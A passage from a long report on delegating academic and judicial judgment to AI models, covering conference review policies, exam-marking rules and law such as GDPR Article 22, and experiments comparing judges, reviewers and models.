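ICLR responded the next day that it would use detectors only to pick out reviews for a closer look, and that reviewers responsible for false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. ICLR's retrospective on the conference describes a milder procedure. The organisers ran two detectors on all of the more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely machine-generated. Area chairs weighed that flag along with other signs of a poor review, and ICLR will drop reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for low quality.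 The retrospective mentions no rejection of a reviewer's own papers on this ground. The organisers did not want to punish people who had used a model for the writing but whose judgments were sound.

That choice fits a conference that had not banned drafting, but it does not catch careful violators. A fluent, plausible review that nobody thought through would probably pass as a good one. ICLR has changed the rule for its next conference. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, anyone who uses a model to write or edit a review must also file the assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. Filing a machine-written assessment as one's own counts as misrepresentation. The rule also makes detection easier. Detectors reliably separate unaided human text from generated text and are unreliable only for text in between, and the self-written assessment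 is supposed to contain no machine text.

### Rejecting a reviewer's own papers

Conferences have few other penalties. They do not pay reviewers, so they cannot effectively fine or dismiss them, and some overloaded researchers would be glad to leave the pool. Rejecting a reviewer's own paper takes away months of work. The penalty also fits reciprocal reviewing, in which authors review papers in exchange for having their own reviewed. The reviewers ICML punished had the option to ask for Policy B.

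The burden on co-authors is harder to defend. Under its rules, ICML can reject every paper by a reviewer who neglects their duties, whatever the paper's merit. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that authors may lose papers because a co-author abused the process, even if they knew nothing about it. A doctoral student could lose her first publication because a co-author pasted a manuscript they were reviewing into a chatbot.

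Justice Marshall's argument about law firms offers some support for this, since people watch their colleagues more closely when they share the penalty for a mistake. But a law partner can read a colleague's brief before it goes to court. A reviewer's co-authors are not allowed to see the manuscript or discuss the review, so they can't supervise the work they are punished for. They can only choose their nominee carefully and remind that person of the rules. Several respondents to the ICML survey suggested something like banning the individual from submitting or reviewing for some years. That would punish the person at fault, though it would still hurt later collaborators.

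The 108 flagged reviewers who had no active paper that depended on their reviewing had their reviews deleted, and repeat offenders among them were removed from the reviewer pool. Other flagged reviewers lost a paper for the same act. The deletions also hurt authors whose papers had received those reviews, because area chairs had to find replacements at short notice, and Agarwal and colleagues expected some of the punished reviewers to stop responding.

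A penalty this heavy requires very good evidence, which the hidden phrases supplied and ordinary detectors do not. Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3 percent error rate at a conference with 75,000 reviews could mean 2,250 false accusations. Which errors matter depends on the rule. Where a conference allows polishing, flagging a polished review means accusing an innocent person. Under a total ban the same flag is correct, so the relevant error rate is the one for unaided human text, which in that test was zero for Pangram and 1 percent for GPTZero. At ICML's scale even 1 percent would mean some 530 wrongful accusations. A total ban is therefore easier to enforce fairly than a partial one, which is an argument in its favour, even though a partial ban is closer to what most people think reviewers should be free to do.

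The trap catches people who upload the PDF and paste the answer back, and the organisers said it was easy to circumvent and publicly known for almost the whole review period. A reviewer who rewrites the output in her own words will probably escape, though she may have delegated just as much. Some respondents concluded that a ban punishes honest reviewers and does nothing about the others. Others preferred a total ban despite the violations, because they expected any permitted use to grow. The ICML figures give the second group some support, since more than a third of respondents under the permissive policy went beyond it. But nearly four in five respondents under the ban reported that they had kept to it, and among reviewers who used no model, the most common reason was the policy itself. The ban evidently changed the behaviour of many more people than those who feared the trap.

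### When the conference itself adds a machine review

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence openly commissioned AI reviews for its 2026 meeting, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it then criticised and revised its own draft. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day, at a cost of under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

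Authors and committee members sent in 5,834 survey responses, each about a single review. They rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors (0.67 points on a five-point scale). They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Nearly half of the committee members said the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and a similar share said it had found concerns a human would have struggled to find. People chose whether to respond, and authors may have rated the AI reviews more generously because those reviews could not recommend rejecting their papers.

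King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reports by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Other results they cite are mixed. In a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, while in a study of 40 cardiology manuscripts, editors who did not know the source preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. King and Worthington's result is the newest, and it weakens Elsevier's 2023 reason for keeping models out. It does not address the objection, held by 11.8 percent of non-using reviewers in the ICML survey, that reviewing belongs to people however good the machines become.

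Open delegation avoids most of the problems of secret delegation. The conference already holds the manuscript and can choose the supplier, set the terms and tell the authors. Readers of a labelled review know that no researcher vouches for it. Because the AAAI system gave no score, its reviews were advice to the people who decided, which is allowed under the old cases on delegated powers. Conferences would be closer to the position of the London dock board if they used a machine's score to decide which papers to reject and had a chair approve the list.

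Other venues are trying more limited uses of AI. In a 2026 NeurIPS experiment, consenting reviewers work with or without a model built into the reviewing site, which logs every exchange. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is deploying an AI reviewer to check whether papers' claims are sound. ICML gave authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before the submission deadline and did not show it to reviewers. ICLR had earlier tested giving reviewers automated feedback on their draft reviews.

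Cheap official machine reviews also give editors a reason to want a referee's own judgment, even if machines review well. An editor who can get a competent machine review for a dollar gains nothing from a referee who secretly sends another. She may even be misled, because she will count two similar reports as independent agreement when both may come from the same model. Emi, borrowing from the economist Alex Imas, makes the related point that if models are good enough to replace reviewers, conferences should run them directly, and if not, reviewers should not pass off a model's opinion as their own.

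## Examiners: marks, theses and automated decisions

A conference can label a machine review as advice because someone else decides which papers to accept. An exam mark is harder to treat as advice, because it usually is the decision or a fixed share of it. Exams also create a lot of marking. Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, counted more than 17 million scripts in the summer 2025 exams for GCSEs (usually taken at 16) and AS and A levels (usually taken at 17 and 18). Exam boards filled about 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them.

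### A mark and a thesis verdict

In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) explains that the marker's task varies with the type of assessment. For a multiple-choice question, the marker only matches the answer to a key, and the academic judgment went into writing the question. Under a points-based scheme, the marker looks for specific creditworthy elements. Under a levels-based scheme, typical for essays, the marker decides which description of performance best fits the answer, and then which mark within that level it deserves.

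It should not matter who applies a mark scheme. Ofqual's rules require consistent marking "regardless of the identity of the Assessor, Learner or Centre". *How GCSE and A Level marking works* describes how senior examiners check samples of paper-based marking and can stop an examiner who falls below the standard. Unlike the dockers in *Barnard*, who were entitled to a decision by one particular board, an exam candidate is entitled to have the scheme applied competently by any of thousands of people.

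A doctoral examiner is much more like the dock board. A university picks a named scholar because of what that scholar knows. In Britain there are usually two examiners, at least one from another university. Each writes a preliminary report, then they question the candidate together in an oral examination (the viva) and agree on a recommendation. They have no mark scheme that sets how original a thesis must be, and no similar scripts to compare it with.

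The viva gives some protection against delegation. An examiner who has read only a model's summary of a chapter will struggle to follow up the candidate's answers about that chapter, and the other examiner may notice. In Australia, examiners have traditionally sent written reports without a viva, so a machine-written verdict would be easier to hide there.

Thesis examiners' use of AI models raises the same two objections as in peer review. A thesis may contain unpublished results or patients' data, so pasting it into a public chatbot can breach confidentiality. A private tool avoids that problem, but if the tool writes the report and the examiner signs it, the candidate still hasn't had the examiner's judgment. University instructions to examiners therefore need to address both objections. An examiner who asks a private model for earlier work that resembles the thesis, and then reads that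 work, has delegated only a search. Using a model for the preliminary report is harder to justify, because that report is meant to record what each examiner thinks before hearing the other's view.

### What exam regulators allow

Ofqual (2024) says it wrote to all awarding organisations in September 2023 to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. It explained that the rules require a human judgment in marking decisions and that AI marking might be biased, inaccurate or opaque. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, quotes the definition behind the human judgment requirement, under which an assessor is "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking".

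Ofqual does not count a program that follows fixed rules set by human experts as AI, so the ban still allows machines to mark multiple-choice papers. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) also calls AI promising for training markers and checking their work, though "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. England's largest exam board, AQA, planned a trial of such checks in 2024, according to Tes (2024). Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026, but BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from an association of teachers of deaf children, says the regulatory approach "remains the same".

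The word "sole" does not clearly cover a case where a model marks 400 essays and an examiner clicks "approve" on each. Williamson, citing legal research, argues that the machine is still the decision-maker if a person approves its decision without challenging it. She also considers using AI as the *primary* marker non-compliant, but says that how much human involvement is enough remains a key regulatory question.

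Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, warned MPs that the present appeals system, in which students can request a second human review, would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). An examiner could mark the script afresh, but if many students asked for a review, boards would need to keep many trained examiners on call. Williamson notes that replacing human markers could erode that expertise, much of which belongs to teachers who mark in the summer.

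Texas has gone further and, since the 2023–24 school year, has used a computer program to score most written answers in its STAAR school tests. The state's education agency trained the program on answers that people had already scored, and sends roughly a quarter of responses to human scorers, including those the program scores with low confidence. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, an industry body, describes a similar arrangement in an unnamed project that reached over 91 percent agreement with moderated benchmark marks. Answers that no person looked at would be a problem under Ofqual's rule, however accurate the scores.

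### How closely machines agree with markers

Most recent studies measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. It equals 1 when two markers always give the same mark and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size, so a four-mark gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-mark gap.

The largest test is *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026). Two qualified examiners independently marked each of 32,534 answers to mock GCSE questions. The models then received the question, the mark scheme and the answer, with a one-line instruction to mark the answer. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. *Vision-Language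 Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) compared models with human markers on 291 judgments from handwritten exams.

| Study | Work marked | Best machine with human markers | Human markers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | GCSE mock, English | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Same | GCSE mock, maths | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Same | GCSE mock, sciences | 0.74 | 0.69 |
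| *Vision-Language Models* | Handwritten exams | 0.73 after extra training, 0.60 without | 0.55 on average |
| Corsi and colleagues | Coursework and exams, Cambridge | 0.62 | Not measured |
| Same | Nottingham | 0.42 | Not measured |
| Same | Manchester Metropolitan | 0.35 | Not measured |

A model can agree with examiners more closely than they agree with each other if it applies their shared standard with less random error. Suppose each examiner's mark is that standard plus some random error of their own. Two examiners then disagree because both make errors, whereas a consistent model adds little error to the comparison with an examiner. If kappa behaves like a correlation, examiners who agree at 0.65 each correlate with the shared standard at about 0.81 (the square root of 0.65). A model that agrees with them at 0.75 would correlate with that standard at about 0.93 (0.75 divided by 0.81).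 This rough calculation suggests that the model marked those English answers more consistently than either examiner alone.

Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI and used its mock exams, and the English result is based on only eight questions. The table shows the best model in each subject, which slightly overstates how well the models did overall. Even so, most of the models they tested marked about as consistently as a second examiner.

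The university results are much weaker. Corsi and colleagues had only one moderated mark per assignment, so they compared their models with earlier studies, in which the correlation between human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. On a comparable measure, the best model reached 0.67 at Cambridge, but at the other two universities the models scored towards the lower end of that range or below it. No model was best at all three universities. Marking degree coursework probably depends more on a department's own habits than marking GCSEs does, so a test at one university is weak evidence of how a model will perform at another.

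All three models also marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low. Averaging their marks did not remove the error, because all three made it. Students near the pass mark or the threshold for a first-class degree would be most affected.

Agreement with human marks also doesn't show that the machine applied the marking scheme. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 versions of the prompt with each of three models. For two of the models, the version that came closest to the human marks left out the university's marking criteria but stated how common each grade was. Machine marks also followed linguistic features of the writing more closely than human marks did. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), models that marked directly matched a human marker better than a pipeline that broke the marking into steps. An examiner who never consulted the criteria would be in breach of duty even if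 the marks were right.

Human examiners have quirks too, but these vary from one examiner to the next. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton, who observes that the public tolerates random error in marking more readily than bias, since random error favours nobody. If one model marked every script, any bias towards a certain style would affect marks across the whole country, and students would soon learn to write in that style. But an exam board can measure a consistent error and correct it for everyone, which it cannot do with the separate quirks of 73,000 examiners. That is a good reason to use machines to check human marking, since the two kinds of error are unlikely to coincide.

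### When a machine's score counts as the decision

European data protection law addresses the examiner who clicks "approve" by giving rights to the student. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must itself provide suitable safeguards.

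The EU's Court of Justice read this broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman credit after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it withheld the details as trade secrets and said its clients made the actual decisions. The Court held that the score itself was a decision under Article 22, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have been less protected, because SCHUFA would not have been the decision-maker and the bank would not have known how the score worked.

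The same Court held in 2017, in a case brought by a trainee accountant, Peter Nowak, that exam scripts fall under the GDPR. A mark that decides a degree class very probably has a significant effect, though a weekly quiz mark probably does not. If an examiner approves 400 machine marks without reading the essays, the university cannot rely on that approval as human involvement. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, says that a purely formal confirmation is not enough and that the person must actually intervene with real authority.

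The harder case is an examiner who skims each essay and nearly always keeps the machine's mark. Under SCHUFA, the machine's mark could itself be the decision. But that ruling concerned two separate organisations, and the Court relied partly on their separation. A court might not extend it to a university that runs its own marking tool, because the university can be held responsible for both the machine's mark and the examiner's review. The rate of agreement is also ambiguous evidence, since an examiner who changes 2 percent of marks may be approving the rest without checking them, or may have read every essay carefully and agreed with the tool. A university could tell the two apart by having examiners mark a sample before they see the machine's marks.

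English exam boards now fall under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in UK law and permits most automated decisions if the person affected can obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when there is no meaningful human involvement, so it is again arguable whether an examiner's click is enough. Ofqual's ban is stricter than the Act.

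The EU AI Act avoids the issue by classifying systems according to their purpose. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* treats a tool as high-risk if it proposes grades for work that counts towards a final evaluation, even if a teacher decides the grade. It exempts programs that only average grades or that flag odd patterns in teachers' marking for a person to investigate. This is close to Ofqual's distinction between marking and checking the markers, although the Act does not ban high-risk tools.

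### Does deference to academic judgment cover a machine?

Courts rarely second-guess marks. In *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000), Lord Justice Sedley said that a court's view on such matters would be "jejune and inappropriate", because universities are equipped to judge them and courts are not. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the ombudsman for students in England and Wales cannot consider complaints about academic judgment either, though it can consider whether a university followed its own procedures.

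In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the US Supreme Court said judges should respect a faculty's academic judgment unless a decision departs so far from academic norms as to show that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". The university had dismissed a student on a six-year medical programme after he failed an important exam, without allowing him the second attempt it had given others. The Court sided with the university.

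This condition fits machine marking almost exactly. Courts defer because an expert considered the work, and that reason no longer applies if no expert did. A student who argues that an essay deserved 68 rather than 58 is challenging academic judgment, but one who argues that nobody read it is alleging a procedural failure, which a court or the ombudsman can examine without assessing the essay.

A university could reply that its academics exercised their judgment earlier, when they wrote the criteria, tested the tool against their own marks and set the rules for referring scripts to a person. This argument is good for multiple-choice papers and perhaps for short factual answers. It is much weaker for essays marked by levels, where, according to Williamson, much of the judgment happens during marking. It fails for a thesis, because nobody can settle in advance what a good answer to an original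 question looks like.

The student still has to find out what happened. The GDPR helps, because a university that makes solely automated decisions must tell students so and, on request, give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Payalef had nothing comparable to use against Judge Richeri, whose deliberations the high court treated as secret. But a university that regards the examiner's click as a human decision will not think it has anything to disclose under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

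## What experiments show about people who sign machine drafts

An examiner who approves 400 machine marks is supposed to notice the bad ones. Brazil's rules for judges and Judge Schlegel's drafting procedure rely on a similar assumption, that people who read a draft will find its mistakes and will not let it change their minds without good reason. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on judges, peer reviewers and people reading tissue samples. They have learned a fair amount about people who form a view before they see the machine's output, but much less about people who start from its draft.

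### Accepting a mistake and drifting towards one

Automation bias does harm when a person accepts a machine's wrong answer, while anchoring on the machine's suggestion can happen whether it is right or wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, shows how to measure the two separately. Participants estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final answer. The researchers counted automation bias only when the participant's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25 percent threshold but the AI's estimate and the final answer were both on the wrong side.

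The anchoring score is the distance the participant moved towards the AI's figure, divided by that distance plus the distance still left. A score of 0 means the participant kept their own estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's.

The same arithmetic works for an essay. Suppose an examiner working alone would correctly give 67, the machine proposes 74, and a first-class mark starts at 70. If she settles on 71, she has moved four of the seven marks towards the machine, a score of 0.57, and has wrongly awarded a first. If she settles on 69, her score is 0.29 and the student's class does not change, so the researchers would record no automation bias, even though the student gets two marks more than she would have given alone.

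Moving towards a machine's answer is sensible if the machine is usually more accurate, but people also move towards numbers that carry no information. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 experiment by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals rolled two dice before choosing a sentence for a defendant. Their sentences shifted towards the number they rolled. A draft judgment is much more persuasive than a dice roll because it gives reasons, many of which will be good.

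Both pathology measures require a record of what the person thought before seeing the machine's draft. Without one, nobody can tell whether an examiner independently thought an essay was worth 74 or moved to that mark because of the draft.

### Judges and models on the same cases

A judge who checks a model's draft will sometimes disagree with its result. How often depends on how differently judges and models decide the same case. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. (Eric Posner is a law professor and the son of Richard Posner, the judge who criticised colleagues for leaving their writing to clerks.)

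The appeal came from a real war crimes trial. An army chief had supported forces that attacked civilians, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. The original experiment gave half the judges a precedent that pointed towards upholding the conviction, and the other half one that pointed towards reversing it. It also described the defendant either as remorseful or as someone who had publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

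The widest gap appeared when the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was remorseful. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, as did 91 percent of the law students, but only 40 percent of the judges did. Across the experiment, sympathy swayed the judges and they paid little attention to precedent, while the model and the students did the opposite. Yet none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so even reasons that a judge writes herself may not reveal what decided the case.

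The experiment was small, averaging about eight judges per version of the case. The precedent was only persuasive, so a judge could lawfully decline to follow it, and remorse might arguably be evidence of the defendant's intent.

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), gave GPT-5 a more ordinary dispute, which 61 federal judges had each been given 50 minutes to decide. A passenger had suffered severe injuries in a car accident, and the court had already valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law would cap that award at $250,000 and Nebraska law would not, so the judge had to choose which state's law applied. Wyoming courts must apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to be the state where both people lived.

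In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer that the designers regarded as legally correct, while the judges gave it 52 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of judges who gave that answer in each version.

| Version of the case | Correct law gave full damages | Correct law applied the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, sympathetic passenger | 100% | 33% |
| Wyoming, sympathetic driver | 75% | 100% |
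| South Dakota, sympathetic passenger | 54% | 18% |
| South Dakota, sympathetic driver | 75% | 33% |

Only 61 judges were spread unevenly over the eight versions, so any single figure is rough. Still, it is fairly clear that judges tended to avoid the cap, especially under South Dakota's looser standard. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her award. They add that a standard gives judges some discretion, so not every departure from the designers' answer was a mistake.

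On these figures, there is nearly an even chance that one of these judges, given a draft from GPT-5, would have reached a different result alone. If so, and she signs the draft, it has changed the outcome, probably towards what most lawyers would call the correct law. If she rewrites it, she may be correcting an unjust result or introducing an error, and lawyers will disagree about which. Scoring only the final answer would therefore reward judges who signed without thinking.

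The model's tendencies can also change with each new version. GPT-4o, used in the war crimes test, avoided the damages cap much as the judges did, while GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro always followed the designers' answer. A judge who had spent a year learning her tool's tendencies might find that an update had reversed them.

### Finding the mistakes

Some drafts are wrong, and a reader may not notice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), researchers had several models take the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models got 72 percent of the facts right, but less than 40 percent of the legal reasoning. Their written rulings named the wrong panel of judges and cited provisions that do not exist. One examiner said that such a ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

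The examiners read carefully because they had to find faults to give a grade. A judge with thirty cases waiting reads a draft mainly to see whether she can sign it. The models have also improved a great deal since that test, and a judge who rarely finds a mistake is less likely to look for one.

Judges who have used such tools at work generally report few problems. The Superior Court of Québec ran a pilot from 8 December 2025 to 16 March 2026. It grouped 42 volunteer judges by field of law, region and comfort with technology, then drew 22 at random from within those groups. The court's *Evaluation Report* (2026) describes nine assistants built into Microsoft Teams, for tasks such as revising text, translating it and finding provisions of the Civil Code. One group of judges had access throughout, a second lost it before the end, and a third received it late. The court collected usage logs,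 surveyed the judges at several points and tested each assistant on ten prepared questions or texts.

The judges held 893 sessions with the assistants, 479 of them with the writing assistant. Of the 19 who answered the final survey, 84 percent said the tools had made some tasks more efficient, and the same share said the tools had not undermined their autonomy or judgment. None reported that AI had influenced a decision. The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations. All seven judges with continuous access and five of the six who started late described the experience as positive, but only one of the six who lost access did. The court concluded that continuous access mattered more than an early start, though in a group of six, one judge's answer shifts the result by 17 percentage points.

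The pilot provides little evidence about checking drafts, because the court configured the assistants to refuse to draft judgments, interpret the law or summarise long texts. The court also told the judges not to enter confidential material from their cases. It planned a control group but dropped it because supporting the participants took too much work. It acknowledges that volunteers are probably more open to technology than their colleagues.

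The reassuring answers also depend on judges noticing what the pilot was meant to detect. The count of hallucinations includes only those that somebody spotted. The assistant that corrects citations invented an author's first name in one of its ten test questions, yet 91 percent of users' ratings of it were positive. The court suggests that users may not notice such rare errors. Survey answers about influence have the same weakness, since the lawyers who threw dice presumably did not think the dice had affected their sentences.

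A much larger trial in Pakistan did include drafting. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes and cites the passages it uses. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups: 1,197 received the tool and training in using it for court work, 180 received the tool and only a general course on technology and law, and a control group of 182 took only the general course. Judges trained to use the tool submitted about 212 more prompts than the control group, and judges with the tool but only the general course submitted about 25 more.

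Pakistan publishes court statistics by district, so the researchers compared districts by the share of judges trained in the first wave. A district at the median, with about a fifth of its judges trained, resolved roughly 1,848 (6.3 percent) more cases a year than a district with none. Appeals per resolved case did not increase. The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that participating judges had written before and after the training. A language model compared each judge's earlier and later opinions without being told which was which. It preferred the later one in about 59 percent of comparisons for the trained judges and 42 percent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices 71 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

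This is good evidence that giving judges a drafting tool with proper training doesn't have to make their judgments visibly worse, but weaker evidence that the judges checked the drafts. The appeals in the data stay within the same courts, and the researchers expect to wait years to see how often higher courts overturn these rulings. A language model comparing two texts will also rate a well-written opinion higher whether or not the judge who signed it had read it.

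JudgeGPT's logs are more direct evidence. In about a fifth of the prompts, judges asked the tool to do what the researchers call substantive delegation, such as assessing the right decision, supplying the reasoning or writing an order without much input from the judge. The logs record what judges asked, but not how carefully they read the answer. A judge who asks for a complete order and spends two hours correcting it leaves the same prompt in the logs as one who signs it in a minute.

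### Deciding before or after the machine

A judge who decides before reading a machine draft should find the draft easier to check, because the judge can compare it with their own decision. Judge Xavier Rodriguez tried this in the Texas election case whose appeal later drew Judge Jones's remark about outsourcing, and he describes the test in Judicature's *Judging AI* (2025). The trial had produced testimony from about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. After publishing his findings on some of the claims, he had a commercial tool running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet draft findings on one of them, a free-speech challenge to a restriction on paid canvassing around postal ballots. He left his published ruling out of the material the tool could search.

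The first draft was 12 pages long, and he found two or three of them relevant. It discussed other parts of the law and parties who had already left the case, and it was vague about which plaintiffs had the right to sue over this restriction. It did apply the same legal standard as he had, so a reader who checked only the conclusion would have found nothing wrong. But he suspected that it applied that standard only because the plaintiffs, who favoured it, had filed more briefs than the defendants.

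Rodriguez then wrote a much longer prompt that named the plaintiffs and asked for examples of witnesses' confusion about the law and for conclusions "showing how" it had limited the plaintiffs' speech. The resulting 10-page draft, which he called impressive, gave specific, accurate examples, such as an organisation that had cancelled its candidate forums. He acknowledges that the improvement came partly from better instructions and partly from the judgments he had built into them. A prompt like this is reasonable for a judge who has already weighed the evidence, but a judge who used it before then would get a persuasive account of one side's case.

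Rodriguez was one judge describing one lawsuit, and he knew which text came from the machine, so we cannot infer from his account how often judges in general would catch such errors. But it does show why knowing the case helps. He had just spent months deciding what mattered, so he could see that most of the first draft was irrelevant.

A much larger test of having a view first involved peer reviewers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025) randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for ICLR 2025 to receive machine feedback. The feedback arrived about an hour after the reviewer submitted, and only the reviewer and the organisers could see it. The system used five language model steps to find vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The researchers did not give it the reviewer's scores and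 designed it not to suggest new ideas for the review.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. The revisions added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs, though the pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. During the review period, 8.1 percent of the feedback group and 7.5 percent of the control group changed at least one score, but the average change in scores did not differ significantly. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of the papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 percent of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

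The machine comments made some reviews clearer without noticeably changing the reviewers' verdicts. That is what one would hope for from help with a finished judgment, but the system had little opportunity to change verdicts because it was not supposed to raise new objections. Nearly three-quarters of reviewers made no meaningful change, and some changes were superficial. For example, one reviewer had asked how a method performed on the Llama model. After feedback that the paper seemed to report this already, the reviewer asked instead about a newer version of Llama.

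Evidence on the reverse order, in which a person sees the machine's output before deciding, comes mostly from risk scores rather than drafts. Before ruling on bail or sentence, judges in some US courts see a computer-generated score for the risk that the defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and found that these scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. Judges often override them. These findings are evidence against the fear that judges simply do what a machine recommends.

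Judges' willingness to reject risk scores may not carry over to drafts. The scores are fairly weak predictors. Given one defendant who went on to reoffend or miss court and one who did not, pretrial tools rank the pair correctly between 64 and 73 percent of the time, so a judge has good reason to trust her own impression. Rejecting a score also adds no work, because she has to make the decision anyway. Rejecting a model's finished draft takes more work the more the draft would have saved, because she must write the ruling herself or at least rework its reasoning, perhaps the evening before another hearing.

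*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds more to a tool's recommendations when she sees them in a larger share of her cases. If real judges behave this way, a trial that gives them a draft in one case out of ten will underestimate how much they would defer to drafts if they had one in every case.

Two studies of peer review also leave unclear whether reviewers had made up their minds before they opened the AI tool. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025) reports that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance at ICLR 2024, while ICML's randomised comparison found no difference in scores.

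None of these studies randomly assigned people to decide before or after reading the draft and then checked what they missed. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Judges would receive the same case file, perhaps a dismissal claim like the one with 300 pages of emails and depositions. One group would write down a provisional result and its main grounds before seeing a model's draft, a second would start with the draft, and a third would work without one. The researchers would plant faults in the drafts, such as an invented case, a real case with the wrong holding and the omission of an important email. They could compare how many faults the first two groups caught, how long each group took and how far the final results moved towards the draft. The last measure matters because a group could catch every invented case and still adopt the draft's conclusion.

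The experiment would need more judges than most of these studies had. If the share who catch a given fault rose from 50 to 70 percent, researchers would need about 93 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. The damages case had 61 judges, too few for even one group. Pakistan's trial had more than enough, and its researchers have already sorted the prompts. In about a fifth of them, the judge had apparently already decided the conclusion and wanted it written up. Judges who had received the targeted training seem to have done this more often.

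## Disclosure and records as proof of human judgment

A judge's signature is poor evidence of how she worked, since a judge who spent two days testing a machine draft and one who signed it unread both produce a signed page. Institutions can respond in four ways. They can ask for nothing beyond the signature, require a declaration that a model helped, require people to keep their prompts and the model's outputs, or wait until someone with authority asks to see how the work was done.

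### Four answers in the existing rules

*Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, a chapter of a 2025 report by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, compares rules from several countries. New Zealand's judges do not need to disclose that they used a chatbot, and English judges are not generally obliged to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. The commission recommended that Victoria not require individual judges to disclose supportive uses of AI, and proposed a public inventory of the AI tools that courts give judges.

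The guidelines that the Supreme Court of Victoria adopted in May 2026 do not require judges to tell the parties about AI use, but they advise judges to tell their staff how much disclosure they expect inside chambers. A judge cannot disclose AI use she doesn't know about, and both Wingate and Neals traced their false citations to a clerk or an intern.

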